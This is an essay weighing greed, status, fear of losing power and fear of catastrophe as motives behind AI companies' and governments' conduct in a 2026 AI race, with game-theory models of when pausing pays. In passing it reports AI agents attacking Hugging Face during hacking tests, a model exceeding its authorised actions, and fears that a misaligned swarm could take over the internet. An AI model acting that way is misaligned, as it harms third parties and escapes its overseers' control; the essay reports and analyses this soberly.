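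The competition view predicted this change best, because it implies that a careful company will give up precautions its rivals don't share. The view that companies fear losing power predicted it too. A company that feared catastrophe above all would have kept the promise, unless it thought pausing alone would achieve nothing. Greed explains why a growing company would want to drop the promise, but not why it would still consider pausing when far ahead, since a greedy company could use that lead to get more. That part of the policy is hard to test while the leading American companies are so close together.

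OpenAI held back three times in the months after an accident in July 2026, when a swarm of its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training, and according to its *Path to Astra* (2026) it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, OpenAI says, "at a real competitive cost". It also shelved the public release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

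A company driven by greed would shelve a release after such an accident, because if it sold a model prone to attacking other people's computers, it could expect lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers. Shelving the release also need not slow the race, because the company can keep using the model in its own research. Musk described this possibility in September, saying that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

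Pausing training is stronger evidence of a fear of catastrophe, since it delays the next model as well as the current one. If OpenAI were driven by status or fear of losing power, we wouldn't expect it to stop without knowing whether its rivals would. Greed can explain part of the decision, because the July attack happened during an internal test, so OpenAI could be held responsible for damage before it had sold anything. The assessment of how much the pauses set OpenAI back is also its own. But fear of catastrophe can explain all three acts, while greed explains the training pauses only if OpenAI expected further accidents to cost it more than the delay.

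### Six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no safety incident had caused the delay. The company wanted to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend).

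A company driven by greed or fear of losing power would protect its models better against theft, because a stolen model helps rivals. Those motives explain work on alignment less well, though customers also prefer a model that behaves well. A six-week delay would use up almost half the lead of a company three months ahead of its nearest rival. The real loss is smaller for Anthropic, since it has continued its smaller research projects. But it has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety, security and related work, mostly from teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). A company that only wanted to look careful could have announced a delay without moving so many people.

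In September, Amodei had explained why he wanted more caution. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned swarm could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. If he believed this, fear of catastrophe explains why Anthropic became more cautious between February and November, even though its commercial rivals were still close behind.

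At first, the only thing Anthropic promised to do on its own was let outsiders watch. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that the September plan made actual slowing depend on others, and compared Amodei with Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had just resigned with a similar warning. Coxon gave up his job while the company was preparing a record share sale, so his fear of catastrophe is easier to believe than that of someone who stayed, as with Rotblat among the physicists. The November delay partly answers Infobae's criticism, because Anthropic then slowed down alone.

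How far it went alone can be compared with what Amodei wants the law to require of every leading developer.

| | What Anthropic does alone | What Amodei wants the law to require |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before a new frontier model helps to improve the next one | 14 days, as a trial | About 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend |
| Outside evaluators inside the company | It has begun working with them | Access close to an employee's at every leading developer |
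| Stopping unsafe training | It decides for itself | The authorities could block training, internal use or release |

Anthropic's 14-day wait, which exempts security and safety research, is about a quarter of the shortest wait that Amodei thinks the law should impose. This gap fits a prisoner's dilemma, in which a company that cares about safety would accept some restraint alone and offer to accept much more if its rivals did too. A greedy company might also choose a short wait to make its request for a law look sincere, but it would have to be willing to accept the longer wait if lawmakers imposed it.

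### Racing in order to set an example

Amodei's reason for competing is that a successful, careful company can pull the others towards better practices, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Status can reward restraint in this way, because developers compete for the approval of people who admire caution.

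Amodei admits that setting an example works best from the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so encourages others to do both. He thinks this is a bad trade if Anthropic's best practices are still far from adequate. Amodei also grants that a company can set an example to some extent from behind. If so, a company that wanted only to set an example could accept second place, unless the benefit of being first was large enough to justify the extra speed.

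Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Thezvi finds that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act as it does. He also doubts Amodei's promise to stop if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, because Amodei doesn't explain how he would find this out.

### Warnings from companies that sell shares

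Revenue gives both companies a strong reason to continue. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) cites one source as saying that Anthropic's annual rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Six weeks at that rate would bring in about $7.5 billion. The training delay postponed whatever revenue a better model would have added, but the immediate loss was smaller than $7.5 billion because Anthropic's existing models stayed on sale.

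Growth is weak evidence of motive, because a company that wants to be safe from its rivals needs revenue as much as a greedy one does. When a company lists its shares, it gains owners who mostly want a return. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, argues that the stock market therefore discourages companies from slowing down, even if their leaders are sincere. In September Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's own listing. Fear of catastrophe could explain that delay, but so could greed, since investors might have paid less for the shares so soon after the attack on Hugging Face.

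Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, without accepting the view, that some readers took Amodei's September essay for a marketing ploy before Anthropic's listing. Quartz had already called Amodei's January essay partly a "positioning statement". A warning that AI might take over the internet can advertise the product, because it implies that the AI is very capable. Amodei's November essay advertised more directly by mentioning that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had helped the company replace outside software with its own, and shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day.

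The dates don't fit the marketing explanation very well. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after a sale that raised $81.3 billion according to UA.News, and Amodei announced the training delay 11 days later. If he had warned of danger only to sell the shares, he had less reason to continue after the sale. Investors also didn't reward warnings consistently. AI stocks fell after the September essay. Anthropic's shares rose more than 10% on the day of the November essay, but The Business Times describes that as a rebound from a slide the week before.

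### Who wants everyone to slow down

According to the section on greed, a company driven by greed would favour a general slowdown when it is ahead and resist one when it is behind, and so would a company seeking status. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, fits this pattern. Meta was trailing the leading companies in September when he implied that the industry didn't need to slow down as a whole, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). But he also said that Meta had delayed a model of its own over safety concerns, so he may believe that each company can manage the danger by itself. If so, fear of catastrophe affects when he releases a model but gives him no reason to seek an agreement.

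Musk doesn't fit the pattern, because he endorsed Amodei's call even though his company was also behind. Altman and Hassabis endorsed it too, all within a day. But these endorsements required no sacrifice, and Musk's remark about research suggests that he didn't expect research to slow.

Google's conduct after Hassabis's endorsement shows that such statements commit a company to little. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), published by the partisan site Freedom Bunker, reports that Google released four leading models between mid-October and 18 November. A company driven by competition, greed or fear of losing power would be expected to praise restraint and carry on. The releases could fit a fear of catastrophe only if Google considered those models safe or thought that holding them back would do no good.

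Altman and Brockman's statement of 30 November committed OpenAI to slightly more. They want developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They propose measuring capability by perplexity (how well a model predicts text) and other tests. OpenAI decided to publish its own perplexity scores over time, although it considers them commercially sensitive.

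Publishing the scores is some evidence against greed, because it gives rivals useful information, but it would also suit a company that wanted everyone to know it was ahead. If Armstrong and colleagues are right about races in which teams know each other's capabilities, publishing might also make rivals who are close behind take more risks. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reprints a post in which Altman wrote that this was "not a natural position" for someone who loves technological acceleration. A statement against the speaker's inclinations deserves a little more trust than one that suits him, but we know Altman's inclinations only from what he says, and his statement doesn't set a level at which OpenAI would stop.

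### Rules that keep rivals out

David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, called it "moat-digging". (A moat is anything that protects a company from competitors.) Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, made a similar complaint after the November essay. According to Freedom Bunker, he argued that regulation suited to companies with many lawyers would let the current leaders write the rules and shut out newcomers.

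Amodei's words give the charge of greed some support. He wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wants to restrict chip exports to China and stop rivals from copying leading models by training on those models' answers without permission. These measures would protect Anthropic's business as well as the American lead. Fear of an authoritarian state explains his support for them equally well, so they don't help us choose between greed and fear.

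The details of Amodei's proposal are better evidence of his motives. He wants the rules to apply only to developers at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt until they became serious rivals. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they followed the rules. A greedy leader would rather have one national rulebook and protection from lawsuits. Thezvi, who distrusts much of what the companies say, strongly agrees with Amodei on both state law and liability.

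The waiting period could either protect the leader or hurt it. Suppose a leader is three months ahead and the rule delays its next model by two months. The lead stays at three months if the rule delays its rival equally, but shrinks to one month if the rival's weaker model falls below the threshold and is not delayed. Ferguson's and Sacks's charge would be much stronger against a version that preserved the lead than against one that let rivals catch up. Anthropic could support the second version to show that fear of catastrophe matters more to it than its position.

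Subscribers may have grounds for complaint even if nobody wanted to keep start-ups out. In September a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, possibly harming their paying customers, according to ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The alleged agreement matches the cartel described in the section on greed.

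Their later conduct doesn't look much like that of a working cartel. OpenAI paused in September, Anthropic delayed training in November, and Google continued to release models. Cartel members would normally hold back together and punish any member that didn't. Amodei had also said openly that companies would need an exemption from competition law to coordinate some of the limits he proposed. Someone who already had a secret agreement probably wouldn't say this in public, though a company that hoped to form a cartel would welcome the exemption. The suit raises a real question about who would benefit from a slowdown, but the public record more strongly suggests that several companies acted separately than that they had a joint plan to raise profits.

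### Signing an accord

Signing the White House Accord in September revealed little about the companies' motives, because the accord is voluntary and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. A greedy company could sign it to avoid stricter rules, a frightened one to learn what its rivals were doing, and one seeking status to appear beside the president. Even Nvidia, which profits from the race by selling chips to the competitors, could sign without expecting to sell fewer.

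The accord became somewhat more informative on 3 December, when officials and the companies set dates. CNA (2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. By then they will also announce how they plan to monitor their models' alignment and keep the models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and aim to have independent board committees meet by then to review compliance.

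Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but a greedy company could hire one and show it very little. Admitting evaluators, as Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to do, is a harder test. Amodei said that Anthropic could remove sensitive information from the evaluators' reports, but not findings merely because they were unfavourable. Thezvi thinks the companies have already given less access than they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Earlier races showed that a company that wants only to be safe would also have reason to protect its secrets, so limited access alone doesn't prove greed. If a company let its evaluators publish a damaging report, that would be much better evidence that it takes the danger seriously.

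## What the American and Chinese governments' conduct shows about motives

American AI leaders often cite China as a reason not to stop. The American and Chinese governments could both force their own companies to slow down, but in autumn 2026 neither wanted to. President Trump said he wanted to keep the American lead, and Chinese officials dismissed the companies' warnings as fear-mongering.

### The American wish to stay ahead

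The White House's July 2025 plan, *Winning the Race*, described the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. Seeking dominance goes beyond seeking security, unless a country believes, as Mearsheimer does, that only the strongest countries are safe.

Some American officials sound afraid. In June 2026 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the "biggest risk" for America on AI was China getting ahead (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn*, 2026). David Sacks said the same month that America led by only six to nine months and that every month counted (Fox Business, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). If he is right, a single 90-day wait of the kind Amodei wants would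 use up a third to a half of that lead, unless China waited too.

Trump sounds more confident. In May he cancelled the signing of an executive order on AI a few hours before the ceremony, explaining that "we're leading everybody" and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). He signed a slimmed-down version two weeks later. In August he said that the United States was leading China "by a lot" (Washington Examiner's *Trump says the US leads the AI race with China*). In September he told Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, that the country must beat China, and he called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax" (Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*).

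He kept to this position abroad. On 19 November he told a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that Americans had invented superintelligence, his administration's word for AI in general, and that he was proud to lead the world in it. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reports that he also rejected "any form of globalist regulation", although he conceded that the technology had some bad elements that needed careful management.

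If Trump believes the lead is large, he could give up some of it for the sake of caution, as someone who sought security and feared an accident would. His refusal to do so fits greed or status better than fear of losing power. But he also says he sees little danger in the technology, and someone who believes that has no reason to give up any of the lead. He may also be telling voters that the lead is large while privately sharing Sacks's worry.

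His pride in being first suggests a status motive, but a better test is whether he would let a trusted ally finish first. The United States does cooperate with allies, and on 15 November it signed a declaration with nine partners, including Britain, Japan and India, on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains. None of the nine is close to overtaking it, so nobody knows how it would react if one were.

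### Selling chips to a rival

Export controls are better evidence of motives than speeches because they cost American companies sales. On 16 November, three days before Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the new rules also cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. The American government therefore cares about more than its companies' revenue, and its other motives might include safety, dominance or first place.

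The American government lets Nvidia sell China its second-tier AI chip, the H200, under licence. When Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow these sales, he said the United States would take 25% of the money. A government driven only by fear of being overtaken would probably not sell its rival chips that could help it catch up.

One answer is that refusing to sell would be worse in the long run. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *America won’t win the AI race by ceding markets* calls broad controls on older chips the wrong way to secure American leadership. Suppose that selling H200s brings Chinese developers two months closer to the American frontier next year, while refusing would send those customers to Chinese chipmakers, whose improved chips would bring the developers four months closer in five years. A government driven by fear should then sell if it expects a long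 race, but not if it expects the race to end next year. Sacks's warning that every month counts makes most sense in a short race, so it is hard to justify both the warning and the sales by fear alone.

The two policies may come from different people, and the government's apparently mixed motives could reflect a compromise between officials who each have one motive. Bessent has spoken of differences between his department and the Commerce Department over chip restrictions, though he later played them down. *U.S. In 'Indefinite' AI Race With China, Congressmen Say* (2026), from the Office of Senator Jim Banks, reports that some members of Congress want a law to keep American AI chips out of China altogether.

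### What China fears

On 14 September, two days after Amodei called for a slower pace, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). According to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*, the state-backed *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook" and accused him of wanting to preserve American hegemony and shut China out of AI governance.

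Amodei had given them some grounds for this by also asking for tighter chip controls and a lasting American lead, so China's rejection of that package is weak evidence of how it would answer an offer to slow down on equal terms. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy but doesn't decide government policy, went further at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December. He said that "development is paramount" and that rules should make AI trustworthy without holding it back (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*).

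Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, finds that OpenAI's chatbot made China anxious about losing ground to the United States and about the regime's own security, since a chatbot might spread ideas that the Communist Party doesn't want people to hear. China responded by regulating generative AI and developing its own. The success of the Chinese company DeepSeek then alarmed the United States and intensified the race, as in the security dilemma that Herz described.

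Like some of the rulers Acemoglu and Robinson describe, China's leaders seem to fear both challengers at home and a foreign rival, so they control how people use AI while pushing companies to improve it. Vesti.bg's *Китай отговори* reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, recently warned that misuse of AI could endanger political security and ideological stability. According to the same report, the leadership treats regulation at home and the international race as separate matters and isn't ready to accept outside limits on development.

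The Carnegie Endowment says that China has had the world's most burdensome AI regulations for the past four years. If Sacks's estimate is right, China was still less than a year behind the United States in June. This is only weak evidence against Trump's view that regulation would make America lose its lead, because many of China's rules are about what AI systems may tell the public. A rule that delayed the training of new models could well slow a country down more.

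Zeng's study mainly covers China's first reaction to ChatGPT, so it can't show how much fear drives Chinese policy now. Mint, citing Bloomberg, reports that the Chinese government presents AI as a tool for economic growth and global power. Either greed or fear would lead a government to want both.

### Whether China is racing for superintelligence

China's published plans partly support Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument that Americans have overstated a Chinese race to superintelligence. Its 2017 plan aimed for world leadership in AI by 2030, but the main targets in its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 are for adoption. The plan calls for more than 70% adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A country can meet such targets with good, cheap models that are a few months behind the best.

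China's chip buying supports the same conclusion. Bessent said on 20 November that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, and that it was probably many years behind. If Chinese leaders expected superintelligence to decide the contest within two years, they ought to buy every H200 they could get. Waiting for domestic chips makes more sense if they expect a long contest and fear depending on a rival that could cut them off, as the United States did with better chips. But this account comes from an American official with an interest in showing that the export controls work.

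However, DeepSeek's founder has said that his company's goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive said in September 2025 that his company was aiming for superintelligence. The government supports DeepSeek and other leading developers, so China could come close to superintelligence even if its leaders care mostly about using AI in factories. An American planner who followed McNamara's rule would prepare for what Chinese companies could build, whatever the government intended. A secret state programme also wouldn't appear in published plans, just as the Soviet biological weapons programme didn't.

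On balance, China seems to be trying hard to catch up and to stop depending on American technology. The evidence that it is racing specifically for superintelligence is much weaker. If this is right, the two governments are partly pursuing different goals, and the United States may be hurrying to beat China to something that China's leaders are not yet trying to reach first.

### From Washington to Shenzhen

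The two governments rejected a slowdown but did begin to talk about AI. Their negotiators discussed it shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in September (China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)). At the summit on 24 September, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, just after Trump had posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is" (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026)).

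The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear what would count as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other. The governments also used different names for the dialogue, which the White House called the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government called the "AI Dialogue" (both statements appear in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

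In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good methods for testing advanced models before release. He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", but warned against illusions about their differences (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Shared testing methods could make both countries' models safer, but would do little to show either government how fast the other was moving.

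Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, and that neither country should launch a major military operation without a person involved. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. The Chinese account mentions human control of AI in general but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi had agreed that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. If both sides interpret the new agreement as Bessent does, it covers much more.

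The understanding may be hard to keep in a war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI so that it can make decisions faster than its adversaries. A side that waited for a human to approve each decision would be at a disadvantage against one that didn't. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. But both leaders have a selfish reason to keep machines from starting wars. A greedy leader would want that as much as a frightened one, so the understanding is little evidence of either man's motives.

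It also does not slow AI development. Bessent said it had nothing to do with the competition, and that American companies had to keep their lead because that was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. By early December neither government had announced a commitment to slow down. Trump expected to see Xi again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

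### Which motives fit the record

The American government's conduct fits a wish to stay first better than a wish merely to be safe. Fear of China explains the export controls, and it would explain the refusal of guardrails if America's lead is as short as Sacks believes. It doesn't explain Trump's confidence very well, and the chip sales seem at least partly motivated by money. I put less weight on status, because being first in AI also brings wealth and military power, and Trump rarely has to choose between status and those other goals.

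A statement by Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, shows why the two motives are hard to separate. On 1 December he denied that the United States was "pursuing the strangulation of China", but said it insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region (The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026)). He may want that balance only for safety, but it would be unfavourable to China, so a policy that reassures the United States will worry China.

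Fear fits China's record somewhat better, including fear of falling behind, of depending on American chips and of losing control at home. Its complaints about hegemony and exclusion also sound like those of Murray's rising powers, which want established powers to accept them as equals. However, a greedy country that was behind would also try to catch up, and China has been behind throughout this race, so nobody has seen what it would do with a secure lead.

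Public statements add very little evidence about motives. Suppose that 95% of frightened governments would call their rival a threat, and that 90% of greedy ones would do the same to justify their plans. An observer who thought the two motives equally likely should, after hearing such a statement, raise the chance that the government is frightened from 50% to only about 51%. Private papers would help more, as they did with OpenAI's founders and McNamara's missile plans, but neither government has published its internal papers on the AI race.

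## When a joint slowdown would be in each side's interest

A government can accept a slowdown out of self-interest if it does better when both sides slow down than when it races alone. Researchers disagree about whether this is true of the AI race, and therefore about which game in game theory describes it. The answer depends on how much the winner would gain, how much the loser would suffer and how likely racing is to end in disaster.

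### The claim that racing is always best

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Critics replied that a ban would go against each country's interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, as saying that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The think tank pointed to Alibaba's plan to pursue superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion.

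That argument supports racing if China races. Racing is the best choice whatever China does only if the United States would also gain by racing while China holds back. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a reason in 2024 to think it would. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, he argued that with a healthy lead, the United States could use part of that lead to work on safety when the danger was greatest, and then negotiate safety rules from a position of strength.

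"Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race" replies that this assumes that China wouldn't attack first and that the American government would want to use its lead for safety. The second assumption looks weak, since President Trump has refused to give up any of that lead.

People who favour racing also argue that safety researchers need advanced systems to study, so slowing AI down would slow safety research too. *Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, grants that this may be partly true. But if development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before a more capable one replaces it. Agreeing on laws and treaties also takes time, however good the AI is.

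### Why so large a prize makes racing dangerous

Katzke and Futerman accept two assumptions behind the case for racing: that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act to survive. They argue that the same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous.

A decisive advantage probably requires a sudden jump in capability, because gradual progress would give rivals time to catch up or interfere. A sudden jump also leaves little time to work out how to control the new system. A system able to defeat the world's armies could kill its makers if they lost control of it.

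A rival that saw the United States building superintelligence might attack the project before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons China might not attack, and find none reassuring. China might not understand what superintelligence meant, but then there would be no race to win. The project might stay secret, but one of that size would be hard to hide. China might expect to win, but only if the race were close, which would leave no spare time for safety. A rival that can steal the research will keep up, but preventing the theft gives it more reason to attack.

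Even a safe victory could put a few people in control of their own country, since whoever could overpower foreign armies could also overpower a parliament. This danger gives citizens a reason to oppose the race, but it may not deter a leader who expects to be in control, and a greedy leader might see that control as another reason to race.

For a security-seeker, the case for a trust game is very strong. Suppose such a state values being safe at 1, and both domination by a rival and loss of control at 0. If both sides hold back and nobody builds superintelligence, it gets 1. If it races alone and is sure to win, but has a 15% chance of losing control, it expects 0.85. It therefore prefers to hold back as long as it trusts the other side to do the same. A greedy state that valued supremacy at 1.2 would expect 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02 from racing, so it would race. At this level of risk, valuing supremacy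 about 18% more than safety is enough to end the trust game, because the state would then race even if it trusted the other side to hold back.

### How much would the winner win?

In "Against racing to AGI", Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner of such a race would gain a decisive advantage. Suppose AI improves in steps. A country at step 30 might dominate one at step 15 but not one at step 29, so the winner would need a long lead. Long leads are hard to keep, because rivals can copy a model by training their own on its answers, or steal it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rate AI companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, where the top level would keep out a determined state.

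AI that helps to build its successors could turn a short lead in time into a large lead in capability. If each step takes three months, a three-month lead puts a country one step ahead, but if AI cuts the time to a week, the same lead puts it about 13 steps ahead. Some philosophers reply that such a fast process would be harder to control, and that a country can't dominate anyone with an AI it doesn't control. That is a good reason to expect less from winning, but it gives the losing country little reassurance.

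They express the argument in payoffs, and warn that only the order of the numbers matters.

| | Racing alone (T) | Both hold back (R) | Both race (P) | Holding back alone (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As advocates of racing see it | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the greed incentive has fallen to zero but the fear incentive is still 1. A country with any doubt about its rival would still race, so this is not quite a trust game. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that cooperation has benefits of its own. If these raised R to 3.5, restraint would be worthwhile once the chance of the rival holding back reached two-thirds.

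They also think that a country's choice affects its rival's. Suppose the rival is 70% likely to hold back if the country does, but 30% likely if the country races. With the payoffs in the last row, the expected payoff is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 for holding back and 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6 for racing. Holding back is then the better choice without any change in the payoffs, provided the rival can see it and has time to respond. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race.

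### A model of the decision to pause

Roussel and colleagues work out how bad a catastrophe has to be before pausing serves a country's own interest. Their preprint has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which called for the ban, but the mathematics is simple enough to check.

Two countries each choose once between racing and pausing. A safe win is worth 1 to a country, and four quantities determine the rest:

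- The *capability gap* is how far one country is ahead in computing power, research and wealth.
- The *winner's advantage*, W, runs from 0 to 1. A country that loses safely gets 1 − W, so it gets nothing if W is 1.
- The *cost of uncontrolled AI*, C, is what both countries lose in a catastrophe, whoever causes it. It can be larger than 1.
- *Technological uncertainty*, σ, is how far the result could differ from what the capability gap suggests.

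The model has four possible outcomes. In it, a country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with no chance if it wins after pausing. Racing also speeds a country up as much as a 0.15 increase in its capability would.

| Outcome | When it happens |
|---|---|
| Both pause | Catastrophe is so costly that neither gains by racing |
| Both race | Winning matters more than the danger, especially when the two are nearly level |
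| Trust game | Each pauses if the other does, and races if the other does |
| Only the country behind races | The leader is far enough ahead to be careful, but its rival takes the gamble |

Take two equal countries with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to about 82%, and its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). This falls to 0.5 when C is about 1.59. The paper's general formula for this threshold is

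C = (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × (chance of losing if both pause) − 1.

If W falls to 0.7, perhaps because the loser can copy the winner's AI, the threshold falls to 0.81. A country then needs to fear catastrophe only about half as much to prefer a joint pause.

A country has much less reason to pause if its rival keeps racing. Pausing cuts its chance of winning from 50% to 18% but lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 15% to about 12%, because the reckless rival will probably win. The next table, calculated from the paper's formulas, gives both thresholds for equal countries.

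| W | σ | Pausing pays if the rival pauses and C is at least | Pausing pays if the rival races and C is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.23 | 1.22 |

In the first row, both countries race if C is below 1.59 and both pause if it is above 8.86. Between those values they are in a trust game, and the trust they need falls quickly as C rises. When C is 2, a country should pause only if its rival is at least 79% likely to pause, but when C is 5, a 20% likelihood is enough.

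More uncertainty (σ) makes a joint slowdown more attractive because racing then adds less to a country's chance of winning. This uncertainty is better understood as the role of luck in who wins. Roussel and colleagues describe it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one of the countries always succeeds in building it.

The fourth outcome requires a capability gap. Suppose one country leads by 0.3, twice what racing adds, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. The leader does better by pausing, whether its rival pauses or races. The trailing country has a 5% chance of winning if it also pauses and an 18% chance if it races, so it races unless C is above about 3.9. A careful leader would therefore have good reason to worry about a desperate rival, though the chance of catastrophe would be under 3% if only the rival raced, compared with 15% if both did.

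### How the motives change the result

For equal countries with σ = 0.1, it is in a country's interest to pause when its rival pauses if the drop from a safe win to catastrophe is at least 2.59 times as large as the drop from a safe win to a safe defeat. If the rival races, it has to be at least 9.86 times as large. The next table applies these thresholds to some invented values, assuming that both countries have the same ones.

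| Motive | Safe win | Safe defeat | Catastrophe | Ratio of the two drops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 30 | −100 | 2.9 | Trust game |
| Greed | 140 | 30 | −100 | 2.2 | Both race |
| Status | 140 | −10 | −100 | 1.6 | Both race |
| Fear of losing power | 100 | −10 | −100 | 1.8 | Both race |
| Fear of catastrophe | 100 | 30 | −700 | 11.4 | Both pause |

Greed raises the value of winning. Status does too, and it also makes second place feel worse. Fear of losing power doesn't change the value of winning, but it makes defeat more painful. Any one of these motives is enough here to turn a trust game, in which each side would slow down if it expected the other to do the same, into a race.

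In this model, 40 points of fear undermine restraint slightly more than 40 points of greed. The greedy country has some reason to be careful because it would also lose its larger prize in a catastrophe, whereas the frightened country values winning no more than before and so has no such reason. A race between frightened countries can therefore be at least as hard to stop as one between greedy countries, unless something makes defeat less terrible.

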